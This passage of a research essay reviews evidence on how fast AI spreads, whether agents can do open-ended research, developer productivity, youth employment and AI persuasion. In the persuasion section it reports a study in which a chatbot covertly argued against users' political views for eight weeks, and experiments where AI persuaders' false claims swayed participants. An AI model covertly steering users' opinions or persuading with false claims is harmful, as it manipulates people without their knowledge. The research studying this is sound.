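In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects to comparing AI with personal computers, because smartphones, search engines and social media are closer to AI and took off within years. A survey of adults also leaves out use by companies and probably misses the heaviest individual users. The blogger still concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The deeper objection is that slow institutions "tell you about institutions", not about the technology they are adopting. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI is normal, but it does not affect the claim about timing, because when AI affects a hospital depends on the hospital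 as well as on the AI.

Advanced AI might also remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption. On this view, as Sarma and colleagues describe it, a highly capable system could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its introduction, while competition pushed reluctant firms to adopt it sooner. Electric motors could not help firms adopt them, so the history of electrification might be a poor guide to how quickly advanced AI would spread.

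How much AI could speed up its own adoption depends on what is causing the delay. Suppose a hospital needs 24 months to introduce a new system: 10 to connect it to patient records and test it, 6 to retrain staff and 8 for a regulator's review. If AI did the technical work in one month and halved the retraining time, the total would fall to 12 months. The review would still take eight of those months, and a better model would shorten it little unless the regulator changed its procedures. AI can do much of the work involved in adoption, but it cannot give legal approval, and some trials have to follow patients for years.

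### What evidence would settle it?

Sarma and colleagues doubt that current data can settle how fast AI will transform the economy. People have adopted AI quickly, which suggests that the barriers are lower than they used to be. The lack of large economy-wide effects suggests that the barriers are still high, but it would also be expected early in a "productivity J-curve", in which firms spend years on training and reorganisation before the benefits appear in the statistics.

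The writer Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling to him. "Where is the growth?" he asks. The J-curve can explain the missing growth as a delay, but the same explanation would be available if the growth were never going to come, so it does not help decide between the two sides.

Sarma and colleagues say the question may stay unresolved until people can see how well more capable systems cope with the barriers, unless researchers develop a theory of how capable a system must be to overcome them.

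Researchers could begin by timing the same step for successive generations of AI. For example, they could measure how long hospitals take to bring a newly approved system into routine use, and which part of the process takes longest. If the time fell from three years to one and then to a few months as models improved, while the rules stayed the same, that would support those who expect rapid diffusion. If better models made little difference, Narayanan and Kapoor's position would look stronger. Researchers would have to count changes in the rules separately, because in those cases politics, rather than AI, would have removed the obstacle.

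None of these measurements would cover progress inside AI companies. Sarma and colleagues treat that as a separate dispute about whether AI could improve very quickly in laboratories before it had much effect on the economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, without customers or a regulator's approval. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed concerned this internal use, and the weaknesses in cryptography came to light in unreleased models. Slow adoption by hospitals does not protect against faster AI research or the weaknesses in cryptography.

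Narayanan and Kapoor gave a partial answer in 2025. They expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, and thought there were limits to how fast research could go. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. A study of more than a billion citations also found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. So if AI produced many more papers, it might speed up the field less than one would expect.

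### What changed by November 2026

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of progress in AI methods was "not directly relevant to the question of impacts". The research programme they announced with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026 gives the pace of progress much more attention. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first of four research directions for STABL, their new organisation, is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They want early warning of AI's possible effects. They also want to test claims about self-improvement, because they doubt the model of progress behind most forecasts of it.

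They still think human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's capabilities will. However, the four theses summarising their position give no timescale, whereas the 2025 essay referred to decades. STABL also plans to measure particular benefits and harms of AI, study labour market disruption and look for ways to make institutions work better.

Kapoor and colleagues now criticise both some AI executives, who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and people who correctly identify an obstacle but treat it as the end of the discussion. For example, if AI designs new drugs quickly, clinical trials will still take years. STABL would go on to examine whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently without making drugs less safe. This weakens the historical argument for slow diffusion,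 because if governments can shorten a delay, past delays are only a guide to what will happen without reform.

### Can AI agents do open-ended research?

The two rejected attempts at AI research described earlier came from the same group's work on self-improvement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call their method a "shadow evaluation". It used unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers.

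The team designed the method to avoid the weaknesses of two common tests. Automatic scoring works only when success can be measured with a number. Blind peer review can deal with open-ended work but is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that are accepted.

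One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a model that analyses tables. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and each had $3,000 for model calls, further credit for experiments and full web access.

On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper received a 2 and the other paper a 1. Yet the agents did nearly all the engineering, including repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who responded had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

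The agents failed mainly through poor judgement. The one working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments, and neither started over. They also lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether the software around the first model had caused its mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same ones, although it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the first model had underspent. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. They also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway superintelligence is near,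 which may have influenced the study's design and interpretation.

The result is compatible with METR's estimate for Anthropic, which covers well-specified tasks. AI that is good at those tasks can greatly speed up a laboratory where people still choose the questions and decide when to abandon an idea. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much progress in AI depends on open-ended research. If developers can make most of that progress by raising measurable scores, the agents' poor judgement may not slow them for long.

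The group plans to repeat the evaluations with newer models. If agents start producing papers that the original authors would accept, we will have much less reason to expect people's judgement to slow progress inside laboratories, even if hospitals still take years to adopt what the laboratories make.

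## What has research on deployed AI found, and how long do its findings hold?

Like Kirgis and colleagues, economists and political scientists who study AI in use have to worry that newer models will behave differently from the ones they studied. They have learned things about work, jobs and political persuasion that they could not have learned from any AGI timeline, but some of their results held for less than a year.

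### Does AI make people faster?

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an early experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 at the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. They gave 758 consultants realistic tasks and let a randomly chosen group use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, the consultants who had it completed 12 per cent more tasks, worked 25 per cent faster and produced better work. On a business problem that the researchers chose because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those without it.

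A prediction of when AI will be able to do a consultant's job would not have shown that the same tool could improve a consultant's work on one task and make it worse on another. But the list of tasks GPT-4 did badly is now only of historical interest.

METR's 2025 trial tested people who knew their work much better. According to Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

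The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete the tasks with AI, but they believed it had cut the time by 20 per cent.

METR's time horizons were growing quickly during the same months, so someone who had seen only those would have expected AI to speed the developers up. A manager who asked the developers would have been misled too. The finding also matters to forecasters, because the AI 2027 team uses how much AI speeds up companies' engineers as an input, and engineers' own estimates are the easiest to get. But the trial was small, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown of 2 to 39 per cent, and the results provide little evidence about beginners or people working on unfamiliar code.

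In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) studied 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. With AI, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time on tasks (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

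METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours without AI and 4.75 hours with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. AI would cut the total from 80 hours to 42, a saving of 48 per cent. If the developer submitted only the eight shorter tasks, the researchers would measure a saving of 5 per cent.

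METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026), estimated a 6 per cent speed-up across the whole sample and 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That suggests developers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were poor judges of how much.

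METR is considering running shorter experiments with better pay, or giving every developer the same tasks. It could also randomly assign developers to use AI for all their work or for none of it, but then even more of the most enthusiastic AI users might refuse to take part. As AI improves, it gets harder to find people who will work without it, which makes the improvement harder to measure.

Other experiments have mostly found that AI saves time. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports time savings of between 15 per cent and more than 50 per cent in fields such as writing, customer support and law, with especially large benefits for less experienced workers. METR's first group was unusually experienced and so may have had less to gain. The review also reports that data on the whole labour market showed limited disruption through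 2025.

### What has happened to jobs and pay?

Denmark is a good place to look for the missing effects, because its government records everyone's earnings and hours each month. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked those records to a survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accountancy, teaching and software development.

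They compared people who had adopted chatbots with similar people who had not, before and after ChatGPT appeared. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

effect = (adopters' earnings after − before) − (non-adopters' earnings after − before)

If adopters' monthly pay rose from 40,000 to 42,000 kroner and non-adopters' pay rose from 38,000 to 40,000, the estimated effect would be zero, even though adopters earned more throughout. Humlum and Vestergaard found effects close to zero on both earnings and hours, and ruled out average effects larger than 2 per cent two years after ChatGPT's release.

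Low use of AI does not explain this result. In workplaces that encouraged chatbots, provided them and trained staff to use them, 93 per cent of workers had tried one for work and 19 per cent said they saved more than an hour a day. Of the users, 85 per cent spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also had new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's output. Employers and employees settle between them whether an hour saved becomes a pay rise, a shorter day or more work, so an AGI forecast cannot predict the outcome.

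Chatbot users were also more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect the average. Ambitious people may be more likely both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job, so this link is weaker evidence than the result for average pay.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US records from the payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast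 as in the rest (89 workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 110).

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not find widespread job losses across the economy. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, not to help with them. A programme for workers who lose their jobs would therefore not reach young people who never got a first job.

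The evidence that AI caused the gap is suggestive but incomplete. The gap persists when the researchers exclude technology firms and computing jobs, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so neither the technology sector nor interest rates seem to explain it. But some trends already differed between exposed and less exposed occupations before ChatGPT's release. The gap also shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The researchers describe their results as early indicators rather than estimates of AI's causal effect.

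The Danish study is a more direct test because it recorded which employers had adopted chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, but employers that encouraged chatbots had not cut back on young workers more than others had. If AI had replaced those workers, one would expect the largest cuts where people used it.

A comparison of adopters with non-adopters would miss some ways that AI could reduce junior hiring. An employer without AI might stop recruiting juniors because it expects to need fewer of them once it buys AI, or it might lose business to a competitor that already has it. The Danish records also end in December 2024, before much of the widening in the United States. The comparison therefore weakens the case that early chatbots displaced young workers, but it cannot show what happened in 2026.

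Fairlie and Wu (2026) analyzed more recent data in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They compared unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers, because unemployment in this group always rises in summer. They found no unusual spike and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people who had no degree. The conclusion was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one.

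This contradicts the payroll study less than it may seem to. A graduate who would once have become a programmer might now work in a less exposed occupation, which would lower employment in programming without raising unemployment. The government survey that Fairlie and Wu used is also much smaller than ADP's data, and a small sample can miss a modest change.

A similar pattern has appeared in South Korea. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports Bank of Korea figures showing that employment of people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 94 per cent of the losses were in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained jobs in the same industries. But the comparison begins five months before ChatGPT's release, so AI may not explain all of the fall.

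The Brookings review *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls the evidence on current effects inconclusive and says it is too early to claim harm to particular groups. This is a fair judgement about cause, but it is too cautious about the pattern itself, which researchers have now seen in several countries. The payroll data are also good evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by mid-2026. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had grown by about 4 per cent since November 2022, compared with 6 per cent overall.

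Employers seem to expect little change in the near future. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that most firms had adopted AI but used it in limited ways, often just by buying subscriptions. Overall, the executives expected AI to reduce employment slightly, and the larger companies planned to cut clerical jobs most.

### How well does AI persuade?

In 2023 Sam Altman predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. AI has become superhuman at persuasion in one setting, text conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Participants held text conversations with either an AI or a human persuader and were not told which. In three of the experiments, they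 rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human opponents were strong. They included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people's views 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers.

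In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

To find out why AI had the advantage, Hackenburg and colleagues made it write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, who took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words. AI had been writing 294 words almost at once. With these limits, the number of factual claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Both true and false claims seemed to persuade people, and participants largely could not tell which were false.

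A correct forecast of when AI will become superhumanly persuasive would not have included these findings. They give platforms and regulators something to try, such as limiting the length and speed of automated political messages. However, the participants were paid to have a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which a campaign cannot usually arrange.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) came closer to ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight weeks. The first group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had a normal chatbot, and the third had a normal chatbot followed by a single conversation in which AI openly tried to persuade them.

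Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

A possible explanation is that the policy seldom came up, so the covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. If so, the result reflects how people use chatbots more than how well covert persuasion works each time it is tried. For someone worried about elections, usage matters more. Even so, a 1-point change among tens of millions of users could decide a very close vote, and a company might find ways to raise a subject more often.

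Campaigns' experience also suggests that getting voters' attention is the main obstacle. The economist Karthik Tadepalli reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that when one campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7 per cent replied. At that rate, a campaign that texted 100,000 voters would get 1,700 replies. Even if every reply led to the full 21-point effect, about 360 people would change their minds, or 0.36 per cent of those contacted.

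Tadepalli also cites the election results. Republicans paid for about 90 per cent of the AI-generated advertising, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect elections and the Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Advertisements are also very different from conversations. The reply rate is more informative, although it comes from a single campaign.

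The communication researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, agrees that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. But he also cites *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that a campaign using AI would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. Scarce attention therefore limits how many people a campaign can persuade, but AI can still be useful to it.

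### Are the findings out of date when they appear?

People who favour forecasting can accept all these results and still object that companies have already replaced the models studied. Researchers know this problem well. David Rand and his colleagues used models such as GPT-4o in the experiments on voters they published in December 2025. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand asked how GPT-5 and Gemini 3, which had come out since the fieldwork, would perform.

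How serious the delay is varies a great deal from study to study. The last column of this table shows how much METR's time horizon would grow between the end of data collection and publication, if it doubled every 3.6 months:

growth during the delay = 2^(months of delay ÷ 3.6)

| Study | Last data | Published | Delay | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | June 2025 | July 2025 | 1 month | 1.2 times |
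| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | March 2026 | 15 months | 18 times |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | May 2026 | June 2026 | 1 month | 1.2 times |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | August 2026 | 2 months | 1.5 times |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | September 2026 | 1 month | 1.2 times |

The figure for the Danish study is close to the actual increase, since Claude Opus 4.6's horizon in February 2026 was also 18 times as long as o1's in December 2024.

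Most of the other delays are short, so slow publication is not the main problem. Findings can also become outdated while a study is being carried out and while people go on citing it. METR published its first trial within about a month of finishing it, but seven months later it thought developers were probably getting more help from AI than they had in the trial. When the first conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' study took place in October 2025, one of the models used, GPT-4o, was already more than a year old.

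Researchers cannot shorten every delay. They have to wait ten months to learn whether a change of opinion lasts ten months, and even longer to learn whether people who missed out on a first job in 2026 earn less in their thirties.

A study of employment also describes the AI that organisations are using, which may be much older than the newest model. If a ministry still relies on a system from 2025, a study of that system is up to date for the ministry. The findings go out of date when the ministry changes how it works, which may be years after a better model comes out. Ways of working can also change quickly, as when many programmers switched from chatbots to agents during 2025.

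The payroll researchers have dealt with the problem by repeating their measurements. Their *Canaries dashboard*, at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, now tracks the employment of young workers, and they plan to update the main results every month. The dashboard currently shows a relative decline of 19 per cent, while the researchers originally reported 13 per cent, using data to July 2025. Comparing the two figures would exaggerate the change, because only the earlier one was statistically adjusted for changes at each firm. On the new measure, the decline was already 15 per cent in July 2025.

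### Which findings have held for newer models?

Findings that depend on what a particular model can do have held up worst. METR's finding of a 19 per cent slowdown is the clearest example. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, note that earlier research had also found chatbots no more persuasive than standard campaign methods. The seven newer models they tested on 19,145 people were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least, but the next set of releases could easily change that ranking.

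Researchers can get longer-lasting results by testing many models at once. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study of 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in which persuasion rose by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in a model's computing power. This trend gives only a rough idea of how persuasive future models might be, because Simon reports that the extra training developers give a model after building it mattered more than its size.

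The same study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The 2026 experiments found the same with newer models and with human persuaders, so the result more likely reflects how people respond to arguments than a peculiarity of GPT-4o.

People's views also drift back after the conversation, whichever model they talked to. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their newer experiments after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. If the 21-point change that Velez and colleagues measured faded by the same proportion as AI's effect in those experiments, about 3 points would be left.

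Some results about people carry over less well. Research on persuasion usually measures opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also measured behaviour, such as signing petitions, and found that AI could have a sizeable effect on it. However, the conversations that changed opinions most were not necessarily the ones that led people to act, so ranking methods by their effect on opinions may not help predict what people will do.

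The gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they worked has less support than its fame suggests, and it may not last. It was measured in 16 developers, and the problems with METR's second trial make it hard to tell whether people misjudge newer tools as badly. METR sensibly still treats developers' estimates of their own speed as unreliable, but a study with 2026 agents and a sound control group would be better evidence.

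The findings about employment have held up fairly well so far. In Denmark in 2024, widespread use of chatbots had no measurable effect on average earnings or hours. In the United States in mid-2026, there was still no sign of general job losses, although the models had improved enormously in between. The two studies measured different things in different countries, so the second does not strictly replicate the first. The gap for young American workers has also lasted through several generations of models and grown.

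Humlum and Vestergaard's interpretation has changed more than their results. In the 2025 version of their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they wrote that their findings challenged the idea of an imminent transformation. In the 2026 version, they still report effects close to zero, but they interpret them as part of an early stage in which employers reorganise tasks before pay or hours change. Both interpretations fit the Danish data but lead to very different expectations for 2028, and only later data can show which is right.

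Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not predict whether the gap for young workers will widen, stabilise or close. Their monthly figures could still give some warning of wider job losses. A gap among experienced workers, or employers dismissing people instead of just hiring fewer, would suggest that the effects were spreading. Neither had become the main pattern by June 2026.

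## How do social scientists and computer scientists study deployed AI together?

Many questions about AI in use require both technical and social knowledge, although economists can count young workers in payroll records without knowing how a language model works. To find out whether an AI system makes a benefits office fairer, for instance, researchers need to know which version the office ran, what it recommended for each claim, why staff sometimes ignored its recommendations, and what would have happened without the system.

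Computer scientists can get access to a system, record what it does, and run the same claim through several models while changing one thing at a time. Social scientists know how to draw a representative sample, separate cause from coincidence, and study an office by spending months in it. They can also use theories of institutions to decide where to look. For example, a political scientist would expect officials to manipulate any figure that affects their careers, and would check for that early.

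In a 2019 *Nature* article, *Machine behaviour*, Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed a joint field for social scientists and computer scientists. They pointed out that most of the people studying how AI systems behaved had built those systems. They wanted researchers to study AI partly as biologists study animals, by examining what it does in its surroundings as well as how it works inside. They borrowed the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen's four questions about a behaviour's mechanism, development, function and evolution. For a program that recommends videos, researchers might ask which signals it responds to, how training produced that response, what the response does for the company, and why other companies copied the design.

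One weakness of the comparison with animals is that a company can replace a model in the middle of a study, whereas a biologist can expect next month's herring gulls to behave like this month's. That weakness matters more now than it did when the article appeared, three years before ChatGPT.

### Measuring the right thing

A joint team can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the idea from the social sciences to computer science. They thought computer scientists often confused a concept with the number used to measure it, and mainly checked whether a model predicted new data well.

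One example is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because unequal access to care meant that less money had been spent on Black patients.

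Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly and costs $9,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $5,000. If the programme accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $7,000, only the first gets help, even if the software predicts both costs perfectly and would pass a test of its accuracy.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They took the finding to the manufacturer, which confirmed it in data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tried an index that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. According to the University of Chicago Booth School of Business, this reduced the bias by more than 80 per cent on one measure.

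Jacobs and Wallach describe checks that could expose such problems earlier. One is whether a measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. A respected New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests that the score was measuring something other than effectiveness. Researchers can also check whether a measure leaves out part of the concept, whether it tracks something it should not, such as race, and whether it predicts related facts that were not used to build it. Agreement with another measure is weaker evidence, because both may have the same flaw, such as counting arrests instead of crimes.

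Better measurement cannot settle every argument about fairness. Some people would give extra care to the sickest patients, and others to the patients who would benefit most. Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to treat such disagreements openly as disputes about values instead of leaving them implicit in the mathematics.

### Analysing usage logs

AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers. Anthropic's system for studying these records without having staff read them is called Clio, or more recently Anthropic Insights. It works roughly as follows:

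1. Researchers draw a sample of conversations and write questions, such as "What task is the user working on?"
2. A model answers the questions for each conversation, leaving out private details.
3. Software groups similar answers together.
4. A model writes a title and short description for each group, and the system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

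Researchers see the descriptions and the size of each group, but never the conversations.

In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) applied the method to one million conversations with Claude. Web and mobile app development was the most common use, at more than 10 per cent. They also tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they knew, and it put 94 per cent in the right category.

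Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first Economic Index also began with about a million conversations from seven days and kept only those about work. In a later edition, Anthropic found that the share of conversations in which people handed Claude a complete task had risen from 27 to 39 per cent.

OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in September 2025, based on more than a million conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of consumer use was unrelated to work. Research confined to workplaces would therefore miss most consumer use.

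Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) described a trial in which outside researchers chose the questions. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford team found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted.

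These results depend on how well Claude judges conversations. Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research* (2026) explains that the published accuracy figures apply only to identifying topics. Nobody had validated Claude's judgements of how people felt or how a model behaved. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if researchers ask it to name one, so they need to allow the answer "nothing notable". Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected the wording had produced misleading categories.

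*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's checks to AI models used as judges more generally. It is also harder to judge whether a task is "consequential" than whether it concerns programming, so the Stanford figure is best treated as approximate. METR did check Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take against times recorded in an earlier study of developers, and found that the two were correlated.

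Whether users' privacy is adequately protected is also disputed. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the August data and failed, but *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that such protections are insufficient without formal guarantees.

Even a perfect analysis of conversation logs covers only what happens in the conversation. It can show that someone asked Claude about a tenancy dispute, but not whether they took the advice or kept the flat. Researchers need interviews or outside records to find that out. Anthropic allows itself to combine people's answers in research interviews with summaries of their Claude use, which could provide some of the missing information.

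### Running field experiments

Logs also cannot show what would have happened without AI. A field experiment can, because researchers decide at random who gets the system in an ordinary workplace. In a made-up example with 40 benefits offices, a joint team might proceed like this:

1. Choose the outcomes in advance, such as the number of claims each office settles and the share it gets right.
2. Give the system to 20 offices chosen at random. Assigning whole offices is safer than assigning individuals, who might share it with colleagues.
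3. Keep the same version of the model throughout, or record every change.
4. Log which claims staff handled with AI in all 40 offices.
5. Compare all the offices that received the system with all those that did not, including staff who never opened it.

Comparing only keen users with everyone else would bring back the problem of selection that METR met in its second trial. The team can still estimate the effect of actual use:

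effect of use = difference in outcome ÷ difference in share of claims handled with AI

Suppose the offices with the system settle 6 per cent more claims than offices without it. Their staff use AI on 60 per cent of claims, while staff elsewhere use their own chatbots on 10 per cent. The estimated effect of using AI is 6 ÷ (0.6 − 0.1), or 12 per cent. The estimate is wrong if the offices with the system also received other help, such as extra training.

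Some computer scientists want much more of this work. In *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) call for randomised trials before AI is widely deployed in high-stakes fields, and for monitoring afterwards. Where a trial would be impractical or unethical, they suggest natural experiments, in which an event such as a policy change happens to divide people into comparable groups. They would accept less rigorous evidence for programmers' tools, but developers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to require stricter evidence for those tools.

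### Observing organisations from inside

An experiment may reveal that AI changed an office's decisions without revealing why. Data & Society's *AI on the Ground*, a programme at a research institute in New York, is based on the view that understanding AI's effects requires observing and talking to the people involved. A typical study has several steps:

1. Agree access with managers and staff, including the freedom to publish.
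2. Watch the work before the AI system arrives, so that there is something to compare.
3. Follow individual cases from desk to desk, noting when people accept, change or ignore the system's output.
4. Interview staff and the people their decisions affect.
5. Check the notes against the system's logs, and look for the same pattern elsewhere.

Suppose a computer scientist finds from an AI system's logs that caseworkers accept 95 per cent of its recommendations. They may trust the system, but a social scientist observing one office learns that rejecting a recommendation means filling in a two-page form, and that each caseworker has a daily target. To measure the form's effect, the team could shorten it in half the offices, chosen at random. If acceptance fell to 80 per cent there and stayed at 95 per cent elsewhere, the extra paperwork would account for 15 percentage points of the acceptance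 rate.

Observation has its own weaknesses. The office studied may not be typical, people may behave differently when someone is watching, and a manager who dislikes the early findings can end the visit.

### Could a summary of public comments miss a new problem?

Another hypothetical example combines these methods. A government agency proposes to move benefit applications online and receives 10,000 public comments. Most give familiar reasons for or against the change. Twenty report a problem that nobody at the agency has considered: the website logs applicants out after ten minutes, which is too little time for many blind people using screen readers.

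A model sorts the comments into themes and writes a summary. The themes cover 9,900 comments, or 99 per cent, but all 20 reports of the new problem are among the 100 left over. The model leaves out comments that fit no common theme, and reports of a new problem are especially likely not to fit. If it left out comments at random, the chance of omitting all 20 reports would be practically zero. Even if the themes covered every comment, the summary could still miss the problem, because the model could file the 20 reports under "complaints about the website".

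Tools like Clio are prone to this error because they drop or merge small groups. That is a sensible way to protect private conversations, but an agency whose comments are already public needs it less.

The example illustrates Daniel Berliner's argument that AI is poor at identifying new problems. In a passage quoted in Farrell and Shalizi's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he adds that relying on known categories could lock in existing political inequalities. Models have improved greatly since Berliner wrote this in 2024, so his claim needs testing on current ones.

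A joint team could design the test as follows:

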